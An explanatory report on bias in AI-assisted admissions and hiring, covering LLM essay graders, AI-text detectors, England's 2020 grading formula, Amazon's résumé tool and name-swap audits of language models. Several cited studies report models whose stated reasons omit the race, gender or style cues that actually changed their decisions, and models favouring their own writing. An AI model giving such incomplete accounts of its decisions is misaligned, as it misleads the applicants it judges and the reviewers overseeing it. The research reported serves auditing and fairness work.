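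A study of a similar tool shows what such evidence could look like. In *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, research assistants and admissions officers marked 3,131 application essays for seven personal qualities. The researchers trained language models on these judgements, and the models reproduced them across demographic groups. The models then scored essays from 309,594 applicants, and the scores helped to predict who would graduate within six years. This second test is more valuable because graduation doesn't depend on what the original readers thought of the essay. Sidney D'Mello, a co-author, told CU Boulder at the time that no college was using the tools and that they should never replace admissions officers.

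On 7 September 2026 the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal policy and spending for Congress, to study how widely colleges use AI to choose students and award scholarships. It also asked how colleges check that the AI's outputs are accurate and "treat applicants impartially". In the letter, signed by its chairman, Tim Walberg, the committee said that some reports suggest colleges are using AI to make final decisions, or considering it, although other colleges say that people make those decisions.

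### Language models as admissions readers

Researchers can't usually examine a university's own system, so they give ordinary language models invented applications and vary the details. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave each applicant a grade average, a number of activities, a number of strong recommendation letters and a name that suggested a race. Google's small Gemma 2B model admitted 26% more white than Black applicants, an impact ratio of about 0.79 (1 / 1.26), just below four-fifths. Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B favoured applicants with Asian names instead.

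Nguyen and Tan then told the models to be fair. They measured how much decisions changed with race alone, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 50. When they told Gemma not to discriminate, its score rose from 13.5 to 19.6. Adding a sentence that rejected affirmative action lowered the score to 0, but only because Gemma then rejected everybody. Several of the fairness instructions made LLaMA accept everybody. A college that checked only the gap between groups would have approved a system that couldn't select students.

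Other models gave disadvantaged applicants an edge. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, created 30,000 profiles with realistic links between income, grades and activities, and asked four models to choose students for 60 US colleges. Applicants who qualified for a fee waiver, a sign of low income, had 1.9 to 5.9 times the odds of admission of similar applicants who did not. These figures leave out Llama 3.1, which rejected nearly everyone unless it had to explain its decisions. Applicants whose parents had not been to college also did better. Yet the models slightly favoured applicants from richer postcodes and private schools, which are subtler signs of background than a fee waiver.

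Whether the fee-waiver effect counts as bias depends on what the college wants. Many US colleges deliberately consider hardship, but Nghiem and colleagues found that the models sometimes rejected strong applicants because they hadn't faced hardship, which goes beyond the usual guidelines.

The two experiments tested different traits, so they don't strictly contradict each other. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven larger models on hiring, loans and 1,500 invented university applications. In the hiring task, several models favoured women and people with Black-sounding names by about 3 to 5 percentage points, which conflicts more clearly with Nguyen and Tan's hiring test, where Gemma 2B favoured white names. Bias can evidently run in opposite directions in different models, so a college needs to test the model it uses and test again when it changes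 models.

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for biases that models' explanations leave out. They made paired versions of each application that differed in one respect and compared the decisions. They counted an effect as hidden if the model cited that difference in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed. Across the three tasks, the hidden influences included English proficiency and formal writing. D'Mello has argued that admissions AI should give explanations so that people can decide how far to trust it. However, an admissions officer who read only these models' explanations would often have missed what changed the decision.

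Essays give a model more to react to than a name does. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 short essays and rewrote each in three ways, with grammar mistakes, in informal language and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They tried to keep the content the same and told two models to ignore style. Out of 10 points, the models took off this much on average:

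| Change | LLaMA 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The same changes made little difference to the scores for mathematics and programming answers, which a model can check for correctness. The essays in the study resembled coursework, and an admissions office may reasonably care about style. But it should decide that openly, and these models marked essays down for style even after the researchers had told them not to. Virginia Tech uses a different model, which may not do this. If it does, a deduction of about one point would be enough to produce the distorted second readings described above.

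The findings on real pupils' essays are mixed. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on more than 25,000 argumentative essays. When the model did guess whether a writer was a native speaker, it was right 75 to 87% of the time. On some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native. Huang and Wilson (2025) compared three language models with a traditional scoring program on 541 essays by children in grades 3 and 4. The language models produced smaller disparities for English learners than the traditional program did, but did not eliminate them.

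### Detectors of AI-written text

The House committee also asked how colleges identify applicants who use AI and how well their methods work. Detection software can be biased against people writing in a second language. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) describes a 2023 test of seven detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for TOEFL, an English-proficiency exam. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of the essays as AI-generated. They were far more accurate on essays by American pupils writing in their first language.

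Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. Language models tend to produce likely words, so the software treats plain, repetitive phrasing as a sign of AI. People writing carefully in a second language often use a narrower range of words and sentence patterns, which produces the same sign even when they wrote the text themselves. Predictability is therefore a proxy for machine writing and partly for being a non-native speaker.

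The 61% figure applies to particular tools in 2023, and later evidence is less uniform. Do, who runs an educational technology company, cites a 2024 study in which a detector flagged none of 160 genuine student assignments. That is encouraging, but a tool that wrongly flags 1% of honest work would still have about a one in five chance of flagging none of the 160. Broader evaluations have found that error rates vary widely between tools.

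A low overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose a tenth of honest applicants are second-language writers, and a detector wrongly flags 10% of them but nobody else. Its overall false-positive rate is 1%, the figure Turnitin gave when it launched its detector. Vanderbilt University calculated that 1% of the 75,000 papers it had checked in a year would mean about 750 false accusations, and it switched the tool off.

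Rejected applicants may never learn that a detector flagged their essays, whereas students accused over coursework can at least produce drafts and defend their work in person. In *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* (Anderson, 2026), a writing teacher who works with low-income applicants says colleges typically don't disclose how their detection systems work. Some students have responded by studying the prose style of chatbots to avoid sounding like them.

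## England's 2020 exam-grading formula and university places

Universities in England make most of their offers before applicants take their A levels, the exams that pupils sit at about 18, usually in three subjects. An offer typically requires certain grades, such as AAB. In 2020 a formula set those grades. It used no machine learning and no data on race, sex, disability or any other characteristic protected by discrimination law. It still favoured pupils in small classes, who were more likely to be at private schools, and it could limit the grades of an outstanding pupil at a school with weak past results.

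On 18 March 2020 the education secretary cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19. About 275,000 pupils still needed some 718,000 A-level grades. He told Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to keep the spread of grades similar to previous years as far as possible. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how the regulator tried to do this.

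For each subject, schools sent in the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the pupils. Ofqual trusted the rankings more because, in past research, teachers were fairly good at putting pupils in the right order, but about half of their estimated grades were right, a third were too high and a sixth were too low. Ofqual therefore kept each school's ranking and used a formula to decide how many of each grade the school would get.

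### How the formula worked

For each grade in each subject, the exam boards estimated the percentage of a school's pupils who should get that grade or better:

P = c + r × (q − p)

- **Past grade distribution (c)** is the percentage of the school's pupils who got that grade or better in the subject, over the previous three years for A levels.
- **Adjustment for earlier attainment (q − p)** allows for a stronger or weaker class than usual, judged by results at GCSE, the exams that pupils take at 16. The boards worked out what percentage of the school's past pupils would have got the grade if they had done as well as pupils nationally with similar GCSE results (p). They then did the same for the 2020 pupils (q).
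- **Share of pupils with matched records (r)** reduces the adjustment when GCSE records are missing. It is the lower of two figures, the share of past pupils with records and the share of 2020 pupils with them.

To find p and q, the boards sorted pupils into ten bands by average GCSE score and looked up how each band had done nationally in the subject. In Ofqual's example, 78.6% of the top band got an A or better, compared with 6.7% of the fifth band and 1.1% of the bottom one.

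Suppose 10% of a school's pupils used to get an A or better in history. This year's class has 25 pupils, 20 of them with GCSE records, and past records are at least as complete, so r is 0.8. If p is 12.5% and q is 20%, then:

P = 10 + 0.8 × (20 − 12.5) = 16%

Since 16% of 25 is four, the four highest-ranked pupils get an A or better and the fifth gets a B. The result is the same even if the teachers gave seven pupils an A, because in a class this size the teachers' grades only helped to rank the pupils.

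The boards then adjusted the grade boundaries across the country so that the totals came close to a national forecast. This could move a pupil just below a boundary up a grade. The fifth pupil in the example might have gained an A this way, for reasons unrelated to the pupil's own work.

### An outstanding pupil at a weak school

The formula used a pupil's GCSE results only to help forecast the A-level grades of the whole class, which made it hard for an exceptional pupil to do better than the school's past results.

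Imagine that nobody at a school has got an A*, the top grade, in the past three years, so c is 0. This year's class of 25 is just like earlier ones, except that a pupil from the top GCSE band has taken the place of one from the fifth. All the records match. In Ofqual's illustration, 36.1% of the top band got an A*, as did 0.5% of the fifth, so the class's forecast rises by:

(36.1% − 0.5%) / 25 = 1.4%

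One pupil is 4% of the class, and under the rounding rule P had to be at least half of that, 2%, for the top-ranked pupil to get the grade. This pupil therefore gets no A* unless the national adjustment supplies one. A different class size would not change the result, because both percentages change in proportion. The same calculation for an A gives 2.9%, so the pupil would get an A.

The same pupil with the same work could have got the top grade at a school where a few pupils had recently got A*s. The formula therefore fails a counterfactual test, since changing only the school changes the result. It used the school's record as a proxy for the pupil's ability.

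Refusing the A* is more likely to be correct, though, because nearly two-thirds of pupils in the top band don't get one. But an exam would have given this pupil a chance to earn it. A method can therefore be about as accurate as possible for a national cohort and still be unfair to someone whose school has never had a pupil like them.

The formula also made little allowance for a school having an unusually good year. When Ofqual tested it on GCSE English language, schools' actual results changed more between 2018 and 2019 than it predicted. Ofqual considered giving extra credit to improving schools but decided against it because steady improvement was rare. Only 0.8% of schools had GCSE results that rose faster than the national average in both 2015 and 2016. That was a good reason not to predict improvement in general, but the decision disadvantaged pupils at the few schools that were improving.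 After results day, several schools told FFT Education Datalab, a research group that analyses school results, that their 2020 results were lower than in any of the previous three years.

### The exception for small classes

Past results are a poor guide when a school enters only a few pupils in a subject, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades in those cases. It measured size with an average that combined this year's entries with the total for the previous three years:

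size = 1 / (0.5 / this year's entries + 0.5 / past entries)

If the size was below 5, pupils simply got their teachers' grades. Above 15, the formula applied in full. In between, the boards blended the two. A school with 3 pupils this year and 9 over the past three years has a size of 4.5, so its teachers' grades stand. With 6 pupils this year and 18 before, the size is 9, and the teachers' grades get 60% of the weight:

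(15 − 9) / (15 − 5) = 0.6

If the teachers gave three of those six pupils an A and the formula alone would have allowed one, the blend allows two.

Teachers' grades were generous on average, so this exception raised results where classes were small. In German, about 70% of schools had classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades, and the share of grades at A or above rose by 13.3 percentage points from 2019. In psychology, where only 8% of schools had classes that small, the share rose by 0.5 points.

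Statisticians at FFT Education Datalab pointed out at the time that private schools were more likely to have small classes (Tes, *Ofqual missed A-level private school bonus*, 2020). They estimated that sixth-form and further-education colleges, which teach large numbers of pupils over 16, had the biggest classes (Channel 4 FactCheck, *Did England exam system favour private schools*).

Ofqual knew in advance that the exception would raise grades. Its simulation suggested an increase of about 0.9 points at A or above. Ofqual considered offsetting this by grading larger classes more harshly, but rejected the idea as unfair to them. Pupils in large classes avoided an extra cut, but they still competed for university places with pupils who had kept generous grades. The grades were meant to show what each pupil would have achieved in an exam. Class size is a reason to doubt the formula, but it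 doesn't affect how well a pupil knows the subject, so the resulting advantage was a bias even though Ofqual had a statistical reason for the exception.

### Results day and the reversal

Pupils received their A-level grades on 13 August 2020. The exam boards had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, about 281,000, and raised only about 2%. Most of the cuts were by one grade, but 3.5% of the teachers' grades, about 25,000, fell by two or more.

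Ofqual's figures show how the share of grades at A or above changed at each type of school:

| Type of school | 2019 | 2020 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy (state-funded, independent of local councils) | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form or further-education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |
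| Other | 24.4% | 28.0% | +3.6 |

The gap between private schools and comprehensives partly reflects their different starting points. Relative to 2019, top grades rose by 10.7% at private schools and 10.1% at comprehensives. Starting points do not explain why top grades rose by only 1.5% at colleges, which is what would be expected if large classes missed out on the exception.

Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but a pupil can miss a university offer by one grade. If the lowered grades had been spread at random, about 77% of pupils taking three A levels would have had at least one result lowered. The real share was probably lower, because the lowered grades tended to be concentrated in schools with optimistic teachers.

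In 2020, 19.5% of pupils taking three A levels got AAA or better, up from 17.9% in 2019. TASO's *A level results and potential impact on disadvantaged students* cites figures from UCAS, the university admissions service, showing that acceptances from the most disadvantaged backgrounds in England were up 7.3% on the previous year's results day. These figures are good evidence that access to university did not collapse overall, but they don't measure how many applicants lost a place because of a lowered grade, since the total stays the same when another applicant takes that place.

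Just before results day, the government promised pupils that they could appeal using a mock exam result. EPI's *A level results 2020 analysis* (2020) pointed out that mock exams vary a great deal between schools. On 17 August, after widespread complaints, the government and Ofqual backed down and agreed to give each pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. By then, universities had spent four days filling places using the calculated grades.

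The reversal restored the lowered grades but did not close the gap between types of school. Private schools still had the largest rise in top grades, with 60.9% of their grades at A or A* (Schools Week's *Private schools got biggest top A-levels boost after grade U-turn*). The small-class exception can't explain this larger rise, because pupils in large classes now had their teachers' grades too. Private schools may have had more pupils close to an A, or teachers who were more generous with top grades.

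### Testing Ofqual's defence

Ofqual's strongest evidence for adjusting teachers' grades was that they were inflated. Accepting them would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year, and the share at A or above from 25.2% to 37.7%. The year before, the share at A or above had changed by about one percentage point. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were more optimistic than others, so accepting every grade would have penalised pupils whose teachers had been strict. Lenon (2020) defended the cuts partly on these grounds in *A-level Results 2020*. This is a convincing case for some correction, but not for tying each pupil's grade so closely to the results of earlier pupils at the same school.

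Ofqual also tested the formula on 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of pupils at schools with at least ten entries in the subject. However, giving every pupil in the country a B would have been within one grade about 68% of the time. The test assumed that teachers' rankings would be correct. EPI warned that teachers might rank disadvantaged pupils too low, which the formula could not correct because it never changed the order. Ofqual's review of earlier research found that such biases were usually small and varied between subjects.

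Schools could not fully check the method. Ofqual published an outline in July but told them in its *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) that it would withhold the exact details until results day, because some schools might otherwise work out their grades early. That concern was reasonable, but confidential checks by outside statisticians would not have created the same problem.

The equality analysis compared gaps between groups in 2020 with those in 2018 and 2019. At grade A or above, the gap between pupils from the best-off and worst-off thirds of neighbourhoods was 7.3 points, compared with 7.6 in 2019. The gap between pupils eligible for free school meals and other pupils widened from 6.1 points in 2019 to 7.1 in 2020, but it had been 6.8 in 2018. Ofqual concluded that there was no evidence of bias.

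These figures are good evidence that the formula did not make old inequalities much worse, but weak evidence that the grades were fair, because a formula built on schools' past results will tend to reproduce past gaps. Treating the figures as proof of fairness would be similar to the mistake St George's made when it took agreement with its selectors as proof that its admissions program worked.

Critics pointed out that the formula cut the share of poorer pupils with a C or above by 10.4 percentage points from their teachers' grades, compared with 8.3 points for the best-off pupils (Tes' *‘No bias’ in grading, Ofqual says* (2020)). Ofqual replied that better-off pupils had higher results to begin with, which left less room for their teachers to be over-generous (Schools Week's *Poorer pupils see greater drop in calculated grades* (2020)). At A and A*, the cuts were larger for better-off pupils,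 according to Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020).

Whether poorer pupils lost out depends on what their grades are compared with. They did worse than better-off pupils at grade C when measured against their teachers' grades. But their results rose slightly more from the previous year, by 2.0 points against 0.7 for better-off pupils. Nobody can say which comparison is closer to the truth, because the pupils never sat the exams.

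Ofqual's data also partly show whether the formula held back outstanding pupils at weak schools. Among pupils with high GCSE results, the share of grades at A or above rose from 44.8% to 48.6% for the poorest third and from 52.1% to 55.8% for the best-off third. High-achieving poorer pupils therefore did not lose ground as a group. But pupils with high GCSE results make up about a third of all pupils, and many went to schools with good results, so the average could easily hide the few whom the formula held back.

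Ofqual's later reviews reached much the same conclusions. Its *Summer 2020 outcomes did not systemically disadvantage students* (2020) again compared the results with those of 2018 and 2019. A summary in FE News' *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (2020) adds that the calculated grades would have matched past patterns between groups more closely than the teachers' grades or the final grades. But Ofqual acknowledged in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* that the process "did not command public confidence".

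## Résumé screening: Amazon's abandoned tool and today's language models

In 2014 a team at Amazon's engineering hub in Edinburgh began building software to find the best job applicants, which it rated from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the software was not treating men and women equally for software-developer and other technical jobs. Dastin (2018) reported this for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five anonymous sources who knew the project.

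The team built 500 models, each for one type of job and location, and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The résumés covered ten years, and most came from men. The models learned to give little weight to skills that IT applicants commonly listed. They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. One of the five people said the models favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

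A shortage of women among past applicants isn't always enough to produce a penalty, though it is the usual explanation. Suppose 900 men and 100 women applied and the company hired 10% of each. The word "women's" would be as common among the successful résumés as among the rest, so a system trained to predict who got hired would not learn to mark it down. It could learn to do so if the company had hired women at a lower rate. Alternatively, the system may have scored applicants by how closely they resembled past candidates, without data on who had been hired. A word that few past candidates used would then count against an applicant even if the company had always treated women fairly. *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Goodman's article for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes this kind of matching. Dastin doesn't report what label the team used, so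 the models may have copied past discrimination or only the shortage of women.

Amazon has not published the code, the data or any selection rates, so nobody outside the company can calculate an impact ratio. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them. It is also unclear whether bias ended the project. The models often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and executives had lost hope in the project by the start of 2017, when the company disbanded the team.

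### Why deleting words was not enough

Amazon edited the models to make them neutral towards the terms it had found. The people who spoke to Reuters said the models could still discriminate in other ways.

In a system that adds up weighted terms, the simplest edit sets the weight of "women's" to zero and leaves the other 49,999 weights alone. Many of those terms also carry a little information about gender. Suppose a verb appears in 30% of men's résumés and 20% of women's. It is then 1.5 times as common among men, which is a weak clue. But ten such verbs, if they occur independently, give:

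1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

If equal numbers of men and women apply, a résumé with all ten verbs is about 58 times as likely to be a man's as a woman's. The true figure would be lower because verbs tend to occur together in real résumés, but the models had thousands of terms to combine. A system that gives each verb a small positive weight can favour men heavily without any single weight looking suspicious.

Retraining without the word may not help either. If the label still favours men, the computer can rely more on the remaining proxies, and many proxies remained in Isley and colleagues' admissions files.

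Deleting more terms could have removed relevant information, since "executed" may describe something an applicant did, and removing every word that men and women use at different rates would remove much of the résumé. It would have been better to train the models to predict how well people did the job, although managers' ratings of performance can also be biased and, as at St George's, there would be no performance data for rejected applicants.

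### How a language model screens a résumé

An employer that screens résumés with a language model doesn't need ten years of its own hiring records, because the model has already learned from a vast amount of general text. Its developer has usually trained it further to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers, and either stage of training can introduce bias.

One way to use such a model is to turn the job description and each résumé into embeddings and rank the résumés by similarity. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the sum. If the job description is (0.8, 0.6), one résumé is (0.6, 0.8) and another is (1, 0), the scores are:

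(0.8 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.96

(0.8 × 1) + (0.6 × 0) = 0.80

The résumé that scores 0.96 ranks higher. The applicant's name is part of the text, so it shifts the numbers slightly and can change the ranking. The other way is to give a chatbot the job description and the résumé and ask it for a decision, a score or a salary.

Researchers test both with name swaps, which are counterfactual tests like Collier's that change only the name on a résumé. The tests need many names because any single name may also suggest an age or social class. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for example, used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender.

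*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) was an early large test of the ranking method. Wilson and Caliskan put 120 names on 554 real résumés, used three embedding models to rank them against 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and looked at which résumés made the top 10%. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. When they compared Black men's names with White men's, the White names did better in every test.

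These percentages count tests, each covering one model and one occupation, so they show how often a group came out ahead but not by how much. The race result also depended on the choice of names. To match the US population, the researchers had picked White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names. When they used equally common names, Black names came out ahead in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. Much of the apparent racial preference may therefore have been a preference for common names. If so, applicants with rare names would still lose out, but engineers would need to fix a different problem.

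### Which groups newer tests find ahead

Later studies mostly ask chatbots for an answer, and they disagree about who benefits.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told 14 models to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to offer candidates a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. Most models also judged 48,048 pairs made up of a man and a woman. The design follows a field experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms and found a 1.6 percentage point advantage for applicants with White names.

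In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller open models on real IT résumés. They always told the models not to discriminate, then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name and location, text about its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

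For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert, estimated a salary, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation for each version.

| Study | Models | Task | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
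| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models | Rank résumés by similarity to a job description | Usually White and male names |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | Yes or no to a phone interview | White names by 2.1 points, men by 1.9 |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 models from 2024 to 2026 | Yes or no to a phone interview | Black names by up to 3.0 points and women by up to 5.8, or no clear gap |
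| Karvonen and Marks | Seven models from 2024 and 2025 | Yes or no to an interview, with company details | Black and female candidates by up to 12 points |
| Keita and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral | Estimate a salary | Men by 1.0 to 2.8% |

**The model tested** explains some of the disagreement. With an identical prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White names, GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured Black names, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past neutrality and then brought them back towards it. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from before 2024 and did not examine any developer's training methods. Gemma 2B, which Nguyen and Tan used in their hiring test, does not fit the pattern because it came out in 2024 and favoured White names.

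**The prompt** can matter as much. In Karvonen and Marks's simple setting, telling the models not to discriminate kept gaps close to zero. When they added details about Meta, the owner of Facebook, the three large commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10%. The researchers suspected phrases in Meta's text such as "people from all backgrounds", but removing them made little difference. Testing a short prompt therefore may not show an employer how the system will behave once its own company description is added.

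The same model can favour women on one task and men on another. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini approved women 1.85 percentage points more often than men, but in Keita and colleagues' test it estimated men's salaries $899 higher on average. A salary question asks for a prediction of what someone would earn, and women earn less than men on average. A model can reproduce that gap in its estimates while still favouring women for interviews. An employer that based its offers on those estimates would pass the gap on to new staff.

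The salary comparison isolates the effect of gender less well than a name swap, however, because Keita and colleagues also gave the male versions words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, they varied these words separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded words raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A man's name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in four of the eight, and in those cases accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. So the models reacted partly to the applicant's gender and partly to the kind of language people use about men and women. Real résumés contain both, although applicants can change only the language.

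The measure affects how large a gap looks. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted about 91% of candidates, so its 2.1-point racial gap gives an impact ratio of about 0.98, which looks negligible. But the same gap means it rejected candidates with Black names about a quarter more often than those with White names. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only about 25% of candidates in the gender test, so its 5.8-point gap gives men an impact ratio of about 0.79, just under the four-fifths threshold.

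Averages can also hide decisions that change in both directions. One open model from OpenAI, GPT-oss-120b, gave different answers to the two candidates in 2,803 of the 24,024 racial pairs, or 12%. It favored the candidate with the White name in 1,382 of these and the candidate with the Black name in 1,421. The model therefore showed almost no overall preference for either race, but an applicant could still lose an interview over a name. Some of the changes may have nothing to do with names, since models can give different answers to identical requests. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit in which the order of the candidates and the handling of ties had effects as large as the demographic ones.

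Testing race and gender separately can also miss bias against a group defined by both. Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 study of about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. Comparing only men's names with women's could miss the effect of adding any name at all. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included nameless résumés and found that one model scored an underqualified candidate lower with either a man's or a woman's name attached, while another scored a well-qualified candidate higher with either.

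No group is favored in every setting, so an employer needs to test its model with the prompt, task and kinds of résumé it will use.

### A correction inside the model

An employer may not be able to catch bias by reading a model's reasons. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the researchers changed the candidate's race or gender. The model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same kind of omission.

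Karvonen and Marks therefore tried to remove the information from the model's calculations. As a language model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, which it passes through a series of layers. Traits such as race and gender often correspond to a direction among these numbers, so the researchers could find it and adjust it:

1. They gave the model short invented scenarios about people of different races or genders and averaged the numbers for each group at every layer.
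2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's and scaled the result by how much each number usually varies. This gave a direction that runs from one group to the other.
3. They measured where each group's average lay along that direction and took the midpoint.
4. When the model read a real résumé, they moved its numbers to the midpoint along that direction and left everything else alone.

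The last step is:

new numbers = old numbers − (position − midpoint) × direction

Suppose the two groups' averages lie at positions 6 and 2, so the midpoint is 4. A résumé at position 5.5 moves down by 1.5 and one at position 1 moves up by 3. Both end at 4, so later layers can no longer use this direction to tell the two groups apart.

In the four open models, the correction reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all of them. It also worked when the researchers replaced names with membership of an alumni network. Without the correction, models had favoured people linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over people linked to Georgetown or Emory. This suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race, because a correction built from unrelated scenarios about race would probably not have removed a preference based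 only on the colleges' prestige.

The method lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder version that set the position to zero, rather than the midpoint, made the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. An employer also needs access to a model's internal numbers, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide. The researchers tested only Black and White candidates and men and women, so the method may not work as well for age or disability, or for a trait with many groups.

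### Do models prefer résumés written by AI?

Writing that sounds like a chatbot's may count against a university applicant but help a job applicant when a model screens the résumé. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common and had language models write a new opening summary for each from the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summaries with the human ones and chose the stronger in each pair.

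The larger models mostly chose their own summaries over the human ones. After the researchers allowed for length, tone and other features of the writing, the bias was between 67% and 82%. This figure is the chance that a model chooses its own summary minus the chance that it chooses the human one. GPT-4o's result of 82% means that it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

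Better writing doesn't seem to explain all of this. Eighteen people also judged a sample of the pairs without knowing who had written what. The three models in this comparison consistently chose their own summaries, even when people thought the human one was better. Their preferences between AI writers were less consistent, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

In a simulation, five human-written résumés competed with five AI-written versions for four interview places. Candidates who had used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantages in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Xu and colleagues tried two remedies:

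| Bias towards the model's own summaries | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Instruction to ignore whether a person or AI wrote it | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Majority vote with two small models | 30% | 23% | 29% |

The vote worked better, but the two small models can outvote the large one whenever they agree. The small models show little preference for their own writing, perhaps because they are less sensitive to style in general. An employer would need to check that the panel still picks good candidates, which these figures don't measure.

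The effect looks smaller when a model is given more of the application. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 500 applications and had nine of those models score the results from 1 to 10. When the scoring models were given only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average. Those by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that people can run free on a laptop, scored 0.53 below. When the scoring models were also given the CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12. In the worst pairing of tools, about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates lost their place to a weaker candidate because of which model had written their letter.

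Xu and colleagues had models choose between two summaries of the same career, so the models could judge only the writing, which probably exaggerates the effect on a full application. Pagan and colleagues' figure is a more realistic estimate of the effect when everyone uses AI, but their study included no human-written letters, so it can't show how much an applicant loses by writing without AI. The small free models did worst throughout, so if poorer applicants rely on them, the choice of writing tool becomes a proxy for income.

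### How far people follow biased advice

In one survey, about 80% of organisations using AI in hiring said they did not reject anyone without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). The university's researchers tested how much protection human review gives.

For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 528 people online to shortlist candidates for 16 jobs. For each shortlist, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men. Two were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four were equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable and helped to disguise the purpose of the study. Participants who ruled him out had to choose either both White candidates and one of the other two, or one White candidate and both of the others.

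The AI advice was simulated, so the researchers could control its bias. They based the moderate level on the behaviour of real embedding models. For high-status jobs, such as construction manager, the results were:

| Bias in the advice | How often the advice favoured White candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 49% |
| None | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate, towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
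| Severe, towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate, towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe, towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

People showed almost no racial preference of their own for these jobs, but when the advice was moderately biased, they reproduced its bias almost exactly, whichever race it favored. They resisted severely biased advice only slightly. Even those who rated the advice as poor often followed it.

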